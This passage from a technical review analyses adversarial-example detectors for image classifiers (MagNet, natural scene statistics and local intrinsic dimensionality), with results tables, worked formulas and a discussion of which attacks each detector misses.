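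| BIM (L2 version) | 1.0 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.50 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool (L∞) | none | 19.1% | 99.4% | none | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| CW (L2) | none | 0% | 99.5% | none | 0% | 93.7% |
| CW (L∞) | none | 0% | 99.8% | none | 0% | 83.0% |
| CW (L0) | none | 0% | 92.0% | none | 0% | 77.5% |

The MNIST results are less impressive than they look, because the bare classifier already labelled 72% to 97% of the FGSM and BIM images correctly. Those six rows therefore provide little evidence about MagNet. An ε of 0.005 lets each pixel change by barely more than one of the 255 steps between black and white. Only DeepFool and the three CW attacks seriously test MagNet on this dataset.

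The attacks on CIFAR-10 did much more damage, so those results are more informative. In each pair of FGSM or BIM rows, MagNet did better against the larger change. This fits its design, since a larger change should push the image further from the manifold and raise the reconstruction error.

Meng and Chen also varied the confidence setting of CW L2, from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10. MagNet's accuracy stayed above 99% on MNIST and above 80% on CIFAR-10. Low-confidence examples lie close to the manifold, where the reformer usually restores the right label and the detectors catch few of them. As confidence rises, the reformer fails more often and the detectors catch more. On CIFAR-10, the combined accuracy dips at intermediate confidence, where the reformer has begun to fail and the detectors are not yet reliable.

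The defence also lowers accuracy on clean images, from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 loss, which Meng and Chen call small, raises the error rate on clean images from 9.4% to 13.2%. Their thresholds let the three CIFAR-10 detectors together reject at most about 2.5% of clean images, which is less than the 3.8 points lost, so the reformer seems to cause part of the loss. In another experiment, Meng and Chen used eight other autoencoders as reformers, without any detectors, and accuracy on clean images was between 88.7% and 89.3%.

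### L1-based adversarial examples

None of these attacks limits the L1 size of the change. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested MagNet against the elastic-net attack. This attack extends CW by penalising the L1 size as well as the L2 size, so it tends to leave unimportant pixels unchanged. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset, using only the classifier without MagNet to create the adversarial examples. An attack succeeded if the image passed MagNet's detectors and was still misclassified after the reformer processed it.

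About 90% of the elastic-net examples succeeded against MagNet on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for CW L2. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) had already defeated MagNet, but its attacker knew about the defence, while the attacker in the elastic-net test did not.

Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet and could not reproduce the original results. The 52% for CW on CIFAR-10 is far worse than the original paper reports, so some of the weakness may come from their copy. Each rate is also the best that an attack achieved over a range of settings, and an attacker unaware of MagNet would not know which setting to choose. But neither point explains the gap between 10% and 90% on MNIST, because both rates come from the same copy of MagNet and the same procedure.

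With advice from Meng, Lu and colleagues then strengthened MagNet. They added two divergence detectors on MNIST, enlarged the autoencoders from 3 to 256 filters per layer, and tried both together:

| Version of MagNet | Accuracy on clean images | Highest elastic-net success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original design | 99.1% | 90% |
| MNIST, divergence detectors added | 97.8% | 56% |
| MNIST, larger autoencoders | 99.2% | 94% |
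| MNIST, both changes | 97.6% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, original design | 83.3% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, larger autoencoders | 83.4% | 94% |

The divergence detectors helped most but lowered clean accuracy by more than one point. The larger autoencoders improved MagNet's results against CW but worsened its worst case against the elastic-net attack, slightly on MNIST and clearly on CIFAR-10. Training the autoencoders on absolute instead of squared error also left MagNet vulnerable, so the choice of training loss does not explain the failure.

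MagNet never trains on attacks, so Meng and Chen argued that it should generalise to new ones. But training on clean images only determines how well the autoencoder copies clean images. It may copy an image outside that distribution well or badly, depending on the direction in which the attack moved the image. Meng and Chen also conceded that their good results might reflect attacks that were too weak.

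### What the autoencoder has to get right

MagNet works only if the autoencoder reconstructs clean images well and adversarial ones badly, but it is trained only to do the first. In *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020) consider this a basic flaw. An attacker changes the pixels very slightly in a way that strongly affects the classifier, and an autoencoder that minimizes pixel error is trained to copy its whole input, including that change.

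They kept the autoencoder but trained it to match the classifier's predictions, by minimising the KL divergence between the predictions for x and for ae(x). The copy, ae(x), may then look nothing like the original. Copies of attacked CIFAR-10 images look like noise to a person, yet the classifier often labels them correctly. After a CW attack on a strong CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy was 16.5% when an autoencoder trained on pixel error corrected the images, and 80.5% when one trained on predictions did. On MNIST the figures were 98.9% and 99.3%.

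The 16.5% accuracy may have a simpler cause than the one they propose. Their autoencoder compresses 3,072 colour values into 40 numbers, and accuracy was between 16% and 17% against every attack they tried, including FGSM at three strengths. If the autoencoder had been copying the attacker's changes, accuracy should have varied with the attack. Because it stayed steady and not far above the 10% expected from random guessing, the result suggests that the copies were too poor for the classifier to recognise. In that case the autoencoder failed to reproduce clean content, which MagNet also assumes it can do.

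When the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence, the version trained on predictions detected CW attacks with an AUC of 0.999 on MNIST and 0.930 on CIFAR-10. For SLIDE, an L1-based attack, the AUC was 0.999 on MNIST and 0.888 on CIFAR-10. Matching predictions therefore seems to help with L1 changes, though less on colour photographs than on digits.

An attacker can also try to stay near the manifold. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) reports that even well-trained detectors struggle with adversarial images made by generative models. These models learn to produce natural-looking images, so an autoencoder might well reconstruct their output closely.

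### Later detectors based on reconstruction

Later researchers kept MagNet's approach but looked for a better model of clean images. *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise* (2021) uses a conditional variational autoencoder. It reports a higher AUC than MagNet's detector against the strongest attack in its tests, and fewer false alarms on images with harmless random noise.

Several newer detectors use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images step by step. *DiffDefense* (Silva, Seidenari and Del Bimbo, 2023) generates an image from random noise, measures its squared error against the input, and adjusts the noise to reduce that error. Five rounds are enough, and the resulting image is always one the diffusion model can generate, so it should be closer to clean images than the attacked input is. After the same number of rounds, clean images had much smaller errors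 than attacked ones, so the error can be used as a detection score.

When used as a reformer on MNIST, this method raised accuracy from 24% to 90% under FGSM with ε = 0.3 and from 1% to 96% under the elastic-net attack. Clean accuracy stayed at 99.1%. The elastic-net result is encouraging, but MagNet was weakest at medium confidence levels, so a fair comparison would need to test both methods at the same settings. Silva and colleagues tested only MNIST and KMNIST, a similar set of handwritten Japanese characters.

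*Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model without reconstructing the image. The model estimates a gradient that points from an image towards more typical images. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains that this gradient tends to be short for images close to the clean data and long for unlikely ones. In a sample of 200 ImageNet images, the lengths for clean and adversarial images overlapped heavily at every noise level.

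Zhang and colleagues therefore add noise to the image at many levels, average the gradients, and compare the result with the averages for clean images. They compare them using a kernel, a similarity measure whose simplest form falls towards zero as the distance between two points grows. An image with low similarity to the clean images gets a high detection score. This method uses the gradient's direction as well as its length, so it draws on more information than a single error value. They report better detection than earlier methods against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In their theoretical argument, they assume that clean data follow a Gaussian distribution, which real images do not.

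MagNet's comparison of two predictions has also spread beyond image classification. *MDD* (2025) protects systems that recognise speakers by voice, by cleaning a recording with a diffusion model and measuring how much the recognition score changes. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) explores a similar signal for detecting attacks on deepfake detectors.

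Some detectors now use reconstruction error to identify AI-generated images, which a diffusion model reconstructs more accurately than photographs. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports that the accuracy of these detectors falls to nearly random under attack, and *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that imperceptible changes can make them ineffective. Those attackers need to raise the error so that a generated image passes for a photograph, whereas an attacker facing MagNet needs to keep it low. The results therefore don't transfer directly to MagNet, but they show that an imperceptible change to an image can change its reconstruction error substantially.

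## Natural scene statistics: classifying the image by its pixel statistics

MagNet learns from examples what clean images look like, whereas the natural scene statistics (NSS) detector starts from a regularity that researchers had already found in photographs. It reduces each image to 18 numbers that describe this regularity. A small classifier then labels the image as clean or attacked based on those numbers, without using the victim classifier.

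### Where the statistics come from

Brightness and contrast vary widely within a photograph. A patch of sky is bright and almost uniform, while foliage is darker and full of detail. *FOVQA* (2021), a paper on video quality, credits Ruderman with finding that dividing out local contrast leaves values that are nearly uncorrelated and follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution.

*No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain* (Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik, 2012) uses this regularity to rate an image without an undistorted original for comparison. The method measures how far the normalised pixels depart from the statistics of natural photographs, which the paper describes as a loss of "naturalness", rather than searching for particular faults such as blur or blocking.

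An adversarial perturbation is also a distortion, though usually too weak to bother a viewer, so the same measurements might reveal it. Akhtar, Monteiro and Falk (2018) had already used such quality measures for detection in *Adversarial Examples Detection Using No-Reference Image Quality Features*. In July 2020, Kherchouche and colleagues proposed three detection methods based on scene statistics. A second paper, *Natural Scene Statistics for Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, followed in September and used a single classifier. In *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021) described the features in full and added a way to repair flagged images.

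### The normalised coefficient

For each pixel I(i,j), the detector computes a mean-subtracted contrast-normalised (MSCN) coefficient:

Î(i,j) = (I(i,j) − μ(i,j)) / (σ(i,j) + c).

Here μ and σ are the weighted mean and standard deviation of the 7 × 7 block centred on the pixel, with the most weight on the nearest pixels. The small constant c prevents division by zero.

A 3 × 3 window is enough to show the calculation. Give the centre a weight of 1/4, its four nearest neighbours 1/8 each and the corners 1/16 each, and let c = 1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. If the centre is 140, the nearest neighbours are 100 and the corners are 60, then

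μ = 140/4 + 100/2 + 60/4 = 100,

σ = √(40²/4 + 0²/2 + 40²/4) ≈ 28.3,

Î = (140 − 100) / (28.3 + 1) ≈ 1.37.

Brightening the whole patch leaves the coefficient at 1.37, and halving the patch's contrast lowers it only to 1.32. The coefficient therefore describes the local pattern and barely depends on the lighting.

Now suppose an FGSM attack raises the centre and the corners by 8 and lowers the other four pixels by 8. The coefficient of this patch rises from 1.37 to 1.58. The same changes to a flat patch in which every pixel is 100 raise the coefficient from 0 to 0.89. Dividing by the local contrast magnifies small changes in smooth areas, so a faint perturbation can noticeably alter the distribution of coefficients.

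### Eighteen numbers per image

For an example photograph, Kherchouche and colleagues show that the coefficients form a roughly Gaussian histogram before an attack and visibly different histograms after FGSM, PGD and CW. To turn such a histogram into numbers, they fit a generalised Gaussian distribution to it:

f(x) = β / (2αΓ(1/β)) · exp(−(|x|/α)^β).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and α is computed from β and the variance σ². When β is 2, the curve is a Gaussian. A smaller β gives a sharper peak and longer tails, and a larger one gives a flatter top.

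A histogram doesn't show where the coefficients were in the image, so the detector also multiplies each coefficient by its neighbour's horizontally, vertically and along both diagonals. The product is positive when both pixels are brighter than their surroundings or both are darker, and negative when one is brighter and the other darker. In the attacked flat patch above, the horizontal and vertical products are negative and the diagonal ones are positive.

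Positive and negative products can have different spreads, so the detector fits an asymmetric generalised Gaussian to each direction.

| Fitted to | Parameter | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | β | how sharp the peak is and how long the tails are |
| Coefficients | σ² | how widely the coefficients spread |
| Products, each direction | ν | the shape of the curve |
| Products, each direction | σl² | the spread of the negative products |
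| Products, each direction | σr² | the spread of the positive products |
| Products, each direction | η | the mean, which shows whether neighbours tend to vary together |

The coefficients contribute two numbers, and the products contribute four in each of four directions, for a total of 2 + 4 × 4 = 18. Only 14 of these are independent, because the mean η in each direction can be computed from the other three parameters for that direction.

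### A classifier for clean and attacked images

The 18 numbers go into a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A kernel allows this boundary to curve. For each dataset, Kherchouche and colleagues trained an SVM on 1,000 clean images and 1,000 PGD examples and used the learned boundary in place of a threshold.

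Because the detector uses only pixels, one copy could protect several classifiers that handle the same kind of image. Its owner could also replace a classifier without rebuilding the detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues add that the detector can run in parallel with the classifier without causing delay.

One detector can be used with many classifiers, but it may not work equally well for all of them. Its training examples come from attacks on a particular classifier, and attacks on another may leave different traces. The review tested this with attack images made using a substitute classifier. For PGD on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 16/255, the detection rate was 93% when the attack used the victim classifier and 91% when it used the substitute. But for BIM at 8/255 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the rate fell from 92% to 32%.

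More fundamentally, the detector cannot tell a harmful perturbation from a harmless one. FGSM adds ε or −ε to each pixel, whichever raises the classifier's error. Reversing every sign gives a perturbation of the same size that tends to lower the error instead. The two altered images should have very similar pixel statistics, so a detector that flags one will probably flag the other, although the classifier is more likely to label the second correctly. This is partly an advantage for an operator who also wants to catch failed attacks, as Xu's group did, but it causes false alarms for one who wants to reject only images that the classifier gets wrong.

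### Results in 2020 and 2021

Kherchouche and colleagues tested the 2020 detector against FGSM, BIM, CW and DeepFool. Aldahdooh and colleagues reported an average detection rate of 90% or more on MNIST and ImageNet and between 80% and 89% on CIFAR-10. CW was harder to detect on ImageNet, where the detector caught 84% of the images with a false positive rate of 6.2%.

The 2021 results are close to perfect. The detector caught every attacked image on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64 × 64 colour images in 200 classes, it missed only 2% of the images attacked with CW. The false positive rate was 1.9% on MNIST, 2.0% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. Kherchouche and colleagues counted only attacks that had fooled the classifier. They call the setting white-box, which they define to include full knowledge of the defence, but they name only the standard FGSM, PGD and CW attacks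 and describe no version designed to evade the detector.

The AUC was about 0.997 or higher for every combination of dataset and attack. These are strong results for attacks that the training set did not include, but FGSM and PGD are closely related, so only CW is a real test of generalisation.

### Adding an adaptive denoiser

The 2021 system sends images that the detector accepts straight to the classifier. Flagged images first go through a denoiser, which is meant to remove the perturbation so that the classifier can label them correctly. Denoising every image would blur the clean ones and lower accuracy.

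MagNet, by contrast, rejects flagged images and sends all the others through its reformer. A false alarm is less harmful in the 2021 arrangement, since a clean image loses some sharpness but still gets a label. However, a missed attack is more dangerous, because the image reaches the classifier unrepaired.

The denoiser is BM3D, an established filter that needs no training. It finds similar patches in the image, stacks them, and applies a three-dimensional transform to the stack. Content that the patches share produces a few large values, while noise produces many small ones. The filter sets every value below a threshold to zero, reverses the transform, and then refines the result in a second pass.

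A threshold that is too low leaves the attack in place, and one that is too high blurs the picture. Kherchouche and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to choose a threshold for each colour channel of each image. To train it, they made 10,000 PGD images and denoised each one with thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125. Among the copies that the classifier labelled correctly, they chose the one most similar in structure to the clean original and used its thresholds as the network's training target. This step makes the denoiser depend on the classifier that labelled the copies, although the paper describes the whole system as usable with any classifier without changes.

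The table gives the share of images that the classifier labelled correctly with the full system in place, except in the first row, which is for the classifier alone on clean images.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 98.5% | 69.2% |
| FGSM | 97.4% | 88.4% | 67.7% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 99.3% | 94.8% | 68.9% |
| CW, confidence 50 | 98.5% | 75.8% | 60.1% |
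| PGD, 1,000 steps, attacker knows the defence | 94.7% | 69.6% | 34.8% |

On CIFAR-10 the detector caught every CW image, so the fall to 75.8% probably happened because the denoiser failed to restore the right labels. In the last row, the attacker computes gradients as if the denoiser returned its input unchanged. The attacker does not try to evade the detector, so the result is little evidence of how well the detector would work against an attacker who did.

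### Attacks too faint to leave a trace

The detector can only work if a perturbation disturbs the statistics before it becomes strong enough to fool the classifier. This can be checked in the review by Aldahdooh and colleagues, who retested the detector with PGD at many strengths and under several norms. They trained it on PGD examples with six L∞ limits, from 0.03 to 0.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

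To make L2 and L∞ limits comparable, the table gives the largest root-mean-square change per pixel value that each limit allows, on a scale of 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so an L2 limit of 0.5 allows a root-mean-square change of at most 0.5/√3,072 × 255 ≈ 2.3. "Accuracy left" is the share of attacked images that the victim classifier still labels correctly.

| Dataset | PGD limit | Largest average change | Accuracy left | Detection rate | False positive rate |
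|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.5% | 13.7% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 8 | 0.8% | 57.1% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 16/255 | 16 | 0.3% | 93.2% | 6.6% |
| SVHN | L2, 1 | 4.6 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| SVHN | L∞, 8/255 | 8 | 0.8% | 95.5% | 0.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | L2, 1 | 2.3 | 1.3% | 23.6% | 21.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | L∞, 8/255 | 8 | 0.02% | 58.2% | 21.8% |
| MNIST | L2, 1 | 9.1 | 70.5% | 62.4% | 0% |
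| MNIST | L2, 2 | 18.2 | 0.8% | 98.6% | 0% |

On the three colour datasets, the L2 attacks fooled the classifier almost every time, but the detector flagged the attacked images only slightly more often than clean ones. The classifier is sensitive to much smaller changes than the statistics are. Fooling both is harder on MNIST, where attacks faint enough to escape detection fairly often leave most digits correctly classified, and the detector catches nearly all attacks strong enough to fool the classifier reliably.

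The detector may miss the L2 attacks because their perturbations are small, because their pattern differs from that of L∞ attacks, or both. Perturbation size clearly affects detection, since raising the L∞ limit from 8/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 increased the detection rate from 57% to 93%.

The 57% is hard to reconcile with the 100% in the 2021 paper, which used nearly the same limit on CIFAR-10, 0.03. The review's group also trained on the whole test set, so its training and test images probably overlapped, which should have raised the rate. The mix of training examples may explain the difference. Four of the six limits in the review were 0.125 or more, and a boundary that suits such heavy perturbations may leave many light ones on the clean side. If so, the near-perfect result depends on training with perturbations about as strong as the attacker's.

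### Attacks that do not resemble PGD

Traces of PGD carry over well to FGSM, which also spreads its changes over the whole image under an L∞ limit. At 16/255 the detector caught 97% or more of the FGSM images on all three colour datasets. With other attacks the results vary widely:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW (L∞), confidence 0 | 2.5% | 27.5% | 11.0% | 32.4% |
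| DeepFool | 98.5% | 50.2% | 58.8% | 27.2% |
| JSMA | 0.01% | 47.1% | 90.2% | 17.0% |

The Tiny-ImageNet column needs to be read against a false positive rate of about 22%, which makes the JSMA result there worse than useless.

CW at zero confidence makes small changes, which may again explain some of its success in evading detection. The 2021 paper used confidence settings of 20 and 50, which require larger changes, and this could explain part of its far better detection results on CW. But size can't explain the JSMA result on MNIST, because JSMA changes a few pixels by a large amount. It also doesn't explain the result for the high confidence attack on MNIST, where the detection rate fell from 59% to 6% when Aldahdooh's group raised the attack's strength from 80 to 128 on a scale of 0 to 255.

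Such failures are possible because an SVM trained on clean images and PGD examples learns a boundary between only those two groups. An image from a third group can have very unusual statistics and still fall on the clean side. A model of clean images alone would avoid this fault, but it would still miss attacks that leave the statistics unchanged. Aldahdooh and colleagues expect that adding other attacks to the training set would help, which is plausible but again requires guessing which attacks to include.

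### Digits, noise and compression

The Gaussian finding doesn't apply to MNIST's handwritten digits, which aren't natural scenes. Most of each image is uniformly black, so most coefficients are exactly 0, and their histogram has a tall spike where a photograph's would have a rounded peak. The SVM can still detect attacked digits as long as clean digits have similar statistics to one another and different statistics from attacked ones.

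MNIST's black background makes detection easy. With the 3 × 3 window and c = 1, an alternating change of a single grey level in a flat area moves the coefficient from 0 to 0.5. PGD alters much of the background, so the review's detector caught all of its images under L∞ limits, with no false alarms. JSMA leaves nearly all of the background black, which fits its detection rate of almost zero. The detector therefore seems to check whether the background is clean rather than whether the image is natural. It might well flag a phone photograph of a digit on paper as an attack if the background had faint noise.

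Noise is a problem for photographs as well. Mittal's group designed these features to respond to any distortion, which includes sensor noise and heavy compression. The SVM has only two classes, clean and attacked, so it must put a noisy but harmless photograph in one of them. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute the detector's 21.8% false positive rate on Tiny-ImageNet to noisy images in the dataset. The 2021 paper reports 2.3% on the same dataset, so the choice of training images must also affect the rate.

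Smoothing may have the opposite effect. On Tiny-ImageNet, Aldahdooh's group also fooled the classifier by rotating and shifting images, and the detector flagged 0.06% of these, far below its rate for clean images. Rotation usually blends neighbouring pixels, which removes fine noise and could make a picture look cleaner than the original. Compression can have either effect, because it discards fine detail but also adds edges between blocks. Its effect on false positives probably depends on its strength and on whether the training images were compressed in the same way.

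The review suggests adding noisy images to the training set and labelling them clean. This should reduce false alarms, but it may also move the boundary so that the detector classifies more of the faint attacks as clean.

### Looking for traces in the frequencies

Other detectors use the Fourier transform to look for similar traces. The transform describes an image as a sum of waves. A wave's magnitude is its strength, and its phase is its position. Fine, alternating changes make the high-frequency waves stronger, even when the changes are hard to see in the image.

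Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, built two detectors on this idea. The first uses only the magnitudes of the input image's waves, so, like the NSS detector, it works without the victim classifier. They report that it detects three common attacks. *Effective and Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples via Benford-Fourier Coefficients* (2020) uses a different set of Fourier-based features and compares attacked images with noisy images as well as clean ones, which tests whether a detector can tell an attack from ordinary noise.

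The second detector by Harder and colleagues also applies the Fourier transform to the outputs of several of the classifier's layers and uses the phases. They report better detection rates than leading detectors on five attacks. However, this version works only with the classifier whose layers it measures.

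## Local intrinsic dimensionality: measuring distances to neighbouring examples in each layer

In every layer of the victim classifier, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector of Xingjun Ma and colleagues finds the clean images whose activations are closest to those of the input and measures how the distances to these neighbours are spread. The input is suspicious if the neighbours are all about equally far away.

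### Dimension as a rate of growth

Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 4, or 2². Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8, or 2³. In m dimensions the factor is 2^m, so anyone who knows two radii and the two volumes can work out the dimension:

m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁).

For a set of images, we can count images instead of measuring volume. Suppose 10 images lie within distance 1 of a given image and 40 lie within distance 2. Doubling the radius multiplies the count by 4, so the images around this one spread out in about two dimensions, even if each consists of 3,072 colour values.

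Formally, let F(r) be the probability that a random image lies within distance r of a given image. The LID at distance r is r·F′(r)/F(r), and the image's LID is the limit of this value as r shrinks to zero. When F(r) is proportional to r^m, the LID is exactly m. Real data are less regular, so the LID is rarely a whole number.

### From neighbour distances to an estimate

The detector can't compute a limit from a finite set of images, so it estimates the LID from the distances r₁, r₂, … r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

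LID = −1 / (mean of log(r_i / r_k)).

The formula works because, when points fill an m-dimensional ball of radius r_k evenly, the average of −log(r/r_k) is 1/m. Two sets of four distances show how it behaves:

| Distances | −log(r_i / r_k) | Mean | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.693, 0.223, 0.105, 0 | 0.255 | 3.9 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 1.0 | 0.223, 0.105, 0.051, 0 | 0.095 | 10.5 |

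In the second row, the nearest neighbour is almost as far away as the fourth. This is typical of high dimensions, where nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. A quarter of the points in a two-dimensional ball are within half its radius of the centre, compared with only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

The LID estimate depends only on the ratios between the distances to the neighbours, so it doesn't measure how far away they are. Multiplying every distance by ten leaves the estimate unchanged.

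### Why an attack might raise the estimate

Like Meng and Chen, Xingjun Ma's group rely on the manifold hypothesis. Most attacks can change any pixel, so they can move an image off the surface where clean images lie, and they probably do.

Suppose the image and the four neighbours in the first row of the table lie on a flat surface, and an attack moves the image perpendicular to that surface by a distance h. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance to a neighbour grows from r to √(r² + h²).

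| Lift h | New distances | LID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.80, 0.90, 1.00 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.71, 0.94, 1.03, 1.12 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 1.12, 1.28, 1.35, 1.41 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 2.06, 2.15, 2.19, 2.24 | 29 |

Lifting an image off its surface lengthens the short distances to its neighbours proportionally more than the long ones, so the distances become more alike and the estimated dimensionality rises. Xingjun Ma and colleagues add that the neighbours of an attacked image probably come from several surfaces, which together span more dimensions than any one of them, and that this also raises the estimate.

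But random noise also moves an image off its surface, so this geometry can't distinguish adversarial examples from noisy images. The detector needs the stronger assumption that, at one or more of the classifier's layers, adversarial examples lie in regions of higher local dimension than clean and noisy images do.

### One estimate per layer

To train the detector, Xingjun Ma and colleagues follow these steps:

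1. Take a minibatch, a random group of 100 clean images.
2. Attack each image to make an adversarial copy, and add random noise to each to make a noisy copy. The noise is as large as the attacker's change.
3. Run all 300 images through the classifier and record the activations of every layer.
4. In each layer, find the k clean images in the minibatch whose activations are closest to those of each image, and estimate the LID from the distances.
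5. Repeat this for other minibatches, then train a logistic regression on the results.

Their CIFAR-10 classifier has 26 layers, counting the input, pooling, dropout and softmax steps, so each image yields 26 estimates. Logistic regression multiplies each estimate by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into the detector's score, which is the probability that the image is adversarial. For a new image, the detector finds neighbours in a minibatch of clean training images.

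The noisy copies count as non-adversarial in training. A classifier should tolerate random noise, so a detector should not reject an image merely because it is noisy. Without these copies, the logistic regression could learn to flag any altered image, which is the weakness of the natural scene statistics detector. Matching the size of the noise to the size of the attack also keeps the logistic regression from telling the two apart by size alone. For JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a lot, the group instead set an equal number of random pixels to black or white.

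On CIFAR-10, the LID estimates began to separate CW examples from the others only in the dense layers near the end of the network, and separated them best in the softmax layer. In that layer, noisy images had almost the same LID as clean ones.

The word "dimension" is a little misleading this late in the network, where images of one class form a tight cluster and a high LID estimate may simply mean that an image belongs to no cluster. A minibatch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains about ten from each class, so a clean image has about nine neighbours in its own cluster. If those nine are at distance 0.1 and eleven neighbours in other clusters are at distance 1, its LID is about 1. An image lying between clusters, with nine neighbours at 0.8 and eleven at 1, has an LID of about 10.

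### Kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty

Xingjun Ma's group compared local intrinsic dimensionality with two measures that Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) had proposed in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. The group also adopted their use of noisy images.

The first measure, kernel density, is high when an image has many close neighbours of the right kind. If the classifier labels an image "cat", the detector compares its activations in the last hidden layer, φ(x), with those of the training images of cats:

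density(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²).

Each cat image adds nearly 1 to the sum if its activations are close to the input's and nearly 0 if they are far away. The bandwidth σ determines what counts as close. A dog image that an attacker has altered to pass as a cat should have a low density, because its activations are no longer near those of dogs but are not quite near those of cats. The measure fails when the attack moves the activations very close to those of real cats.

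For such cases, Feinman and colleagues added Bayesian uncertainty, which measures how much the predictions vary when the classifier is run 50 times with a random part of the network switched off each time. Predictions tend to be unstable for images near the boundary between two labels, but not for images far beyond it, which a version of BIM produces by continuing after the label has changed. On CIFAR-10, only 4% of these images had higher uncertainty than their originals, but 98.8% had lower density. The two measures therefore complement each other, and a logistic regression on both reached an AUC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN.

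Kernel density depends on how far away the neighbours are, while the LID depends on their distances relative to one another. Shrinking the second set of distances in the first table by 12% gives it the same mean as the first set, 0.8. With a bandwidth of 1, the average kernel value is then 0.53 for both sets, but their LIDs are still 3.9 and 10.5. Xingjun Ma and colleagues construct a similar case with 50 neighbours, in which a normal and an adversarial point have the same density but LIDs of 1.53 and 4.36.

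### Results on five attacks

Xingjun Ma and colleagues tested their method against FGSM, JSMA, the L2 version of CW and two versions of BIM. BIM-a stops as soon as the label changes, and BIM-b always takes 50 steps. They trained a separate detector for each attack and tested it on equal numbers of clean, noisy and adversarial images. The table compares the AUC of these detectors with that of detectors combining kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty.

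| Dataset | Detector | FGSM | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | CW (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | density + uncertainty | 0.824 | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.954 |
| MNIST | LID | 0.969 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.922 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | density + uncertainty | 0.704 | 0.813 | 0.989 | 0.889 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.998 | 0.959 | 0.989 |
| SVHN | density + uncertainty | 0.869 | 0.836 | 0.995 | 0.932 | 0.907 |
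| SVHN | LID | 0.976 | 0.876 | 0.997 | 0.951 | 0.976 |

LID did better in all 15 comparisons. The group describe the margins as large, which is true for FGSM but not for BIM-b, where the older measures were already almost perfect. LID also had more information in this comparison, since it uses every layer and kernel density uses only one.

The group also trained detectors on FGSM alone, the simplest attack, and tested them on the others on CIFAR-10:

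| Detector trained on FGSM | FGSM | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | CW (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.649 | 0.692 | 0.897 | 0.857 | 0.912 |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 0.705 | 0.817 | 0.027 | 0.868 | 0.913 |
| LID | 0.824 | 0.823 | 0.916 | 0.899 | 0.933 |

The uncertainty detector's AUC of 0.027 means it ranked almost every BIM-b image as less suspicious than the clean and noisy ones. LID was somewhat less accurate on BIM-b, JSMA and CW than when it was trained on those attacks, but it remained useful. The researchers conclude that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties.

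*Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, a later retest by Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper, casts doubt on this. On a larger CIFAR-10 classifier, a logistic regression trained on the LIDs of FGSM images had an AUC of about 0.50 on five other attacks, no better than guessing. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached between 0.74 and 0.84 with the same estimates, so they did contain useful information. On ImageNet, however, the random forest averaged only 0.53. Whether a detector trained on one attack can detect another thus seems to depend on the classifier and the dataset as much as on the attacks.

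### The number of neighbours and the size of the minibatch

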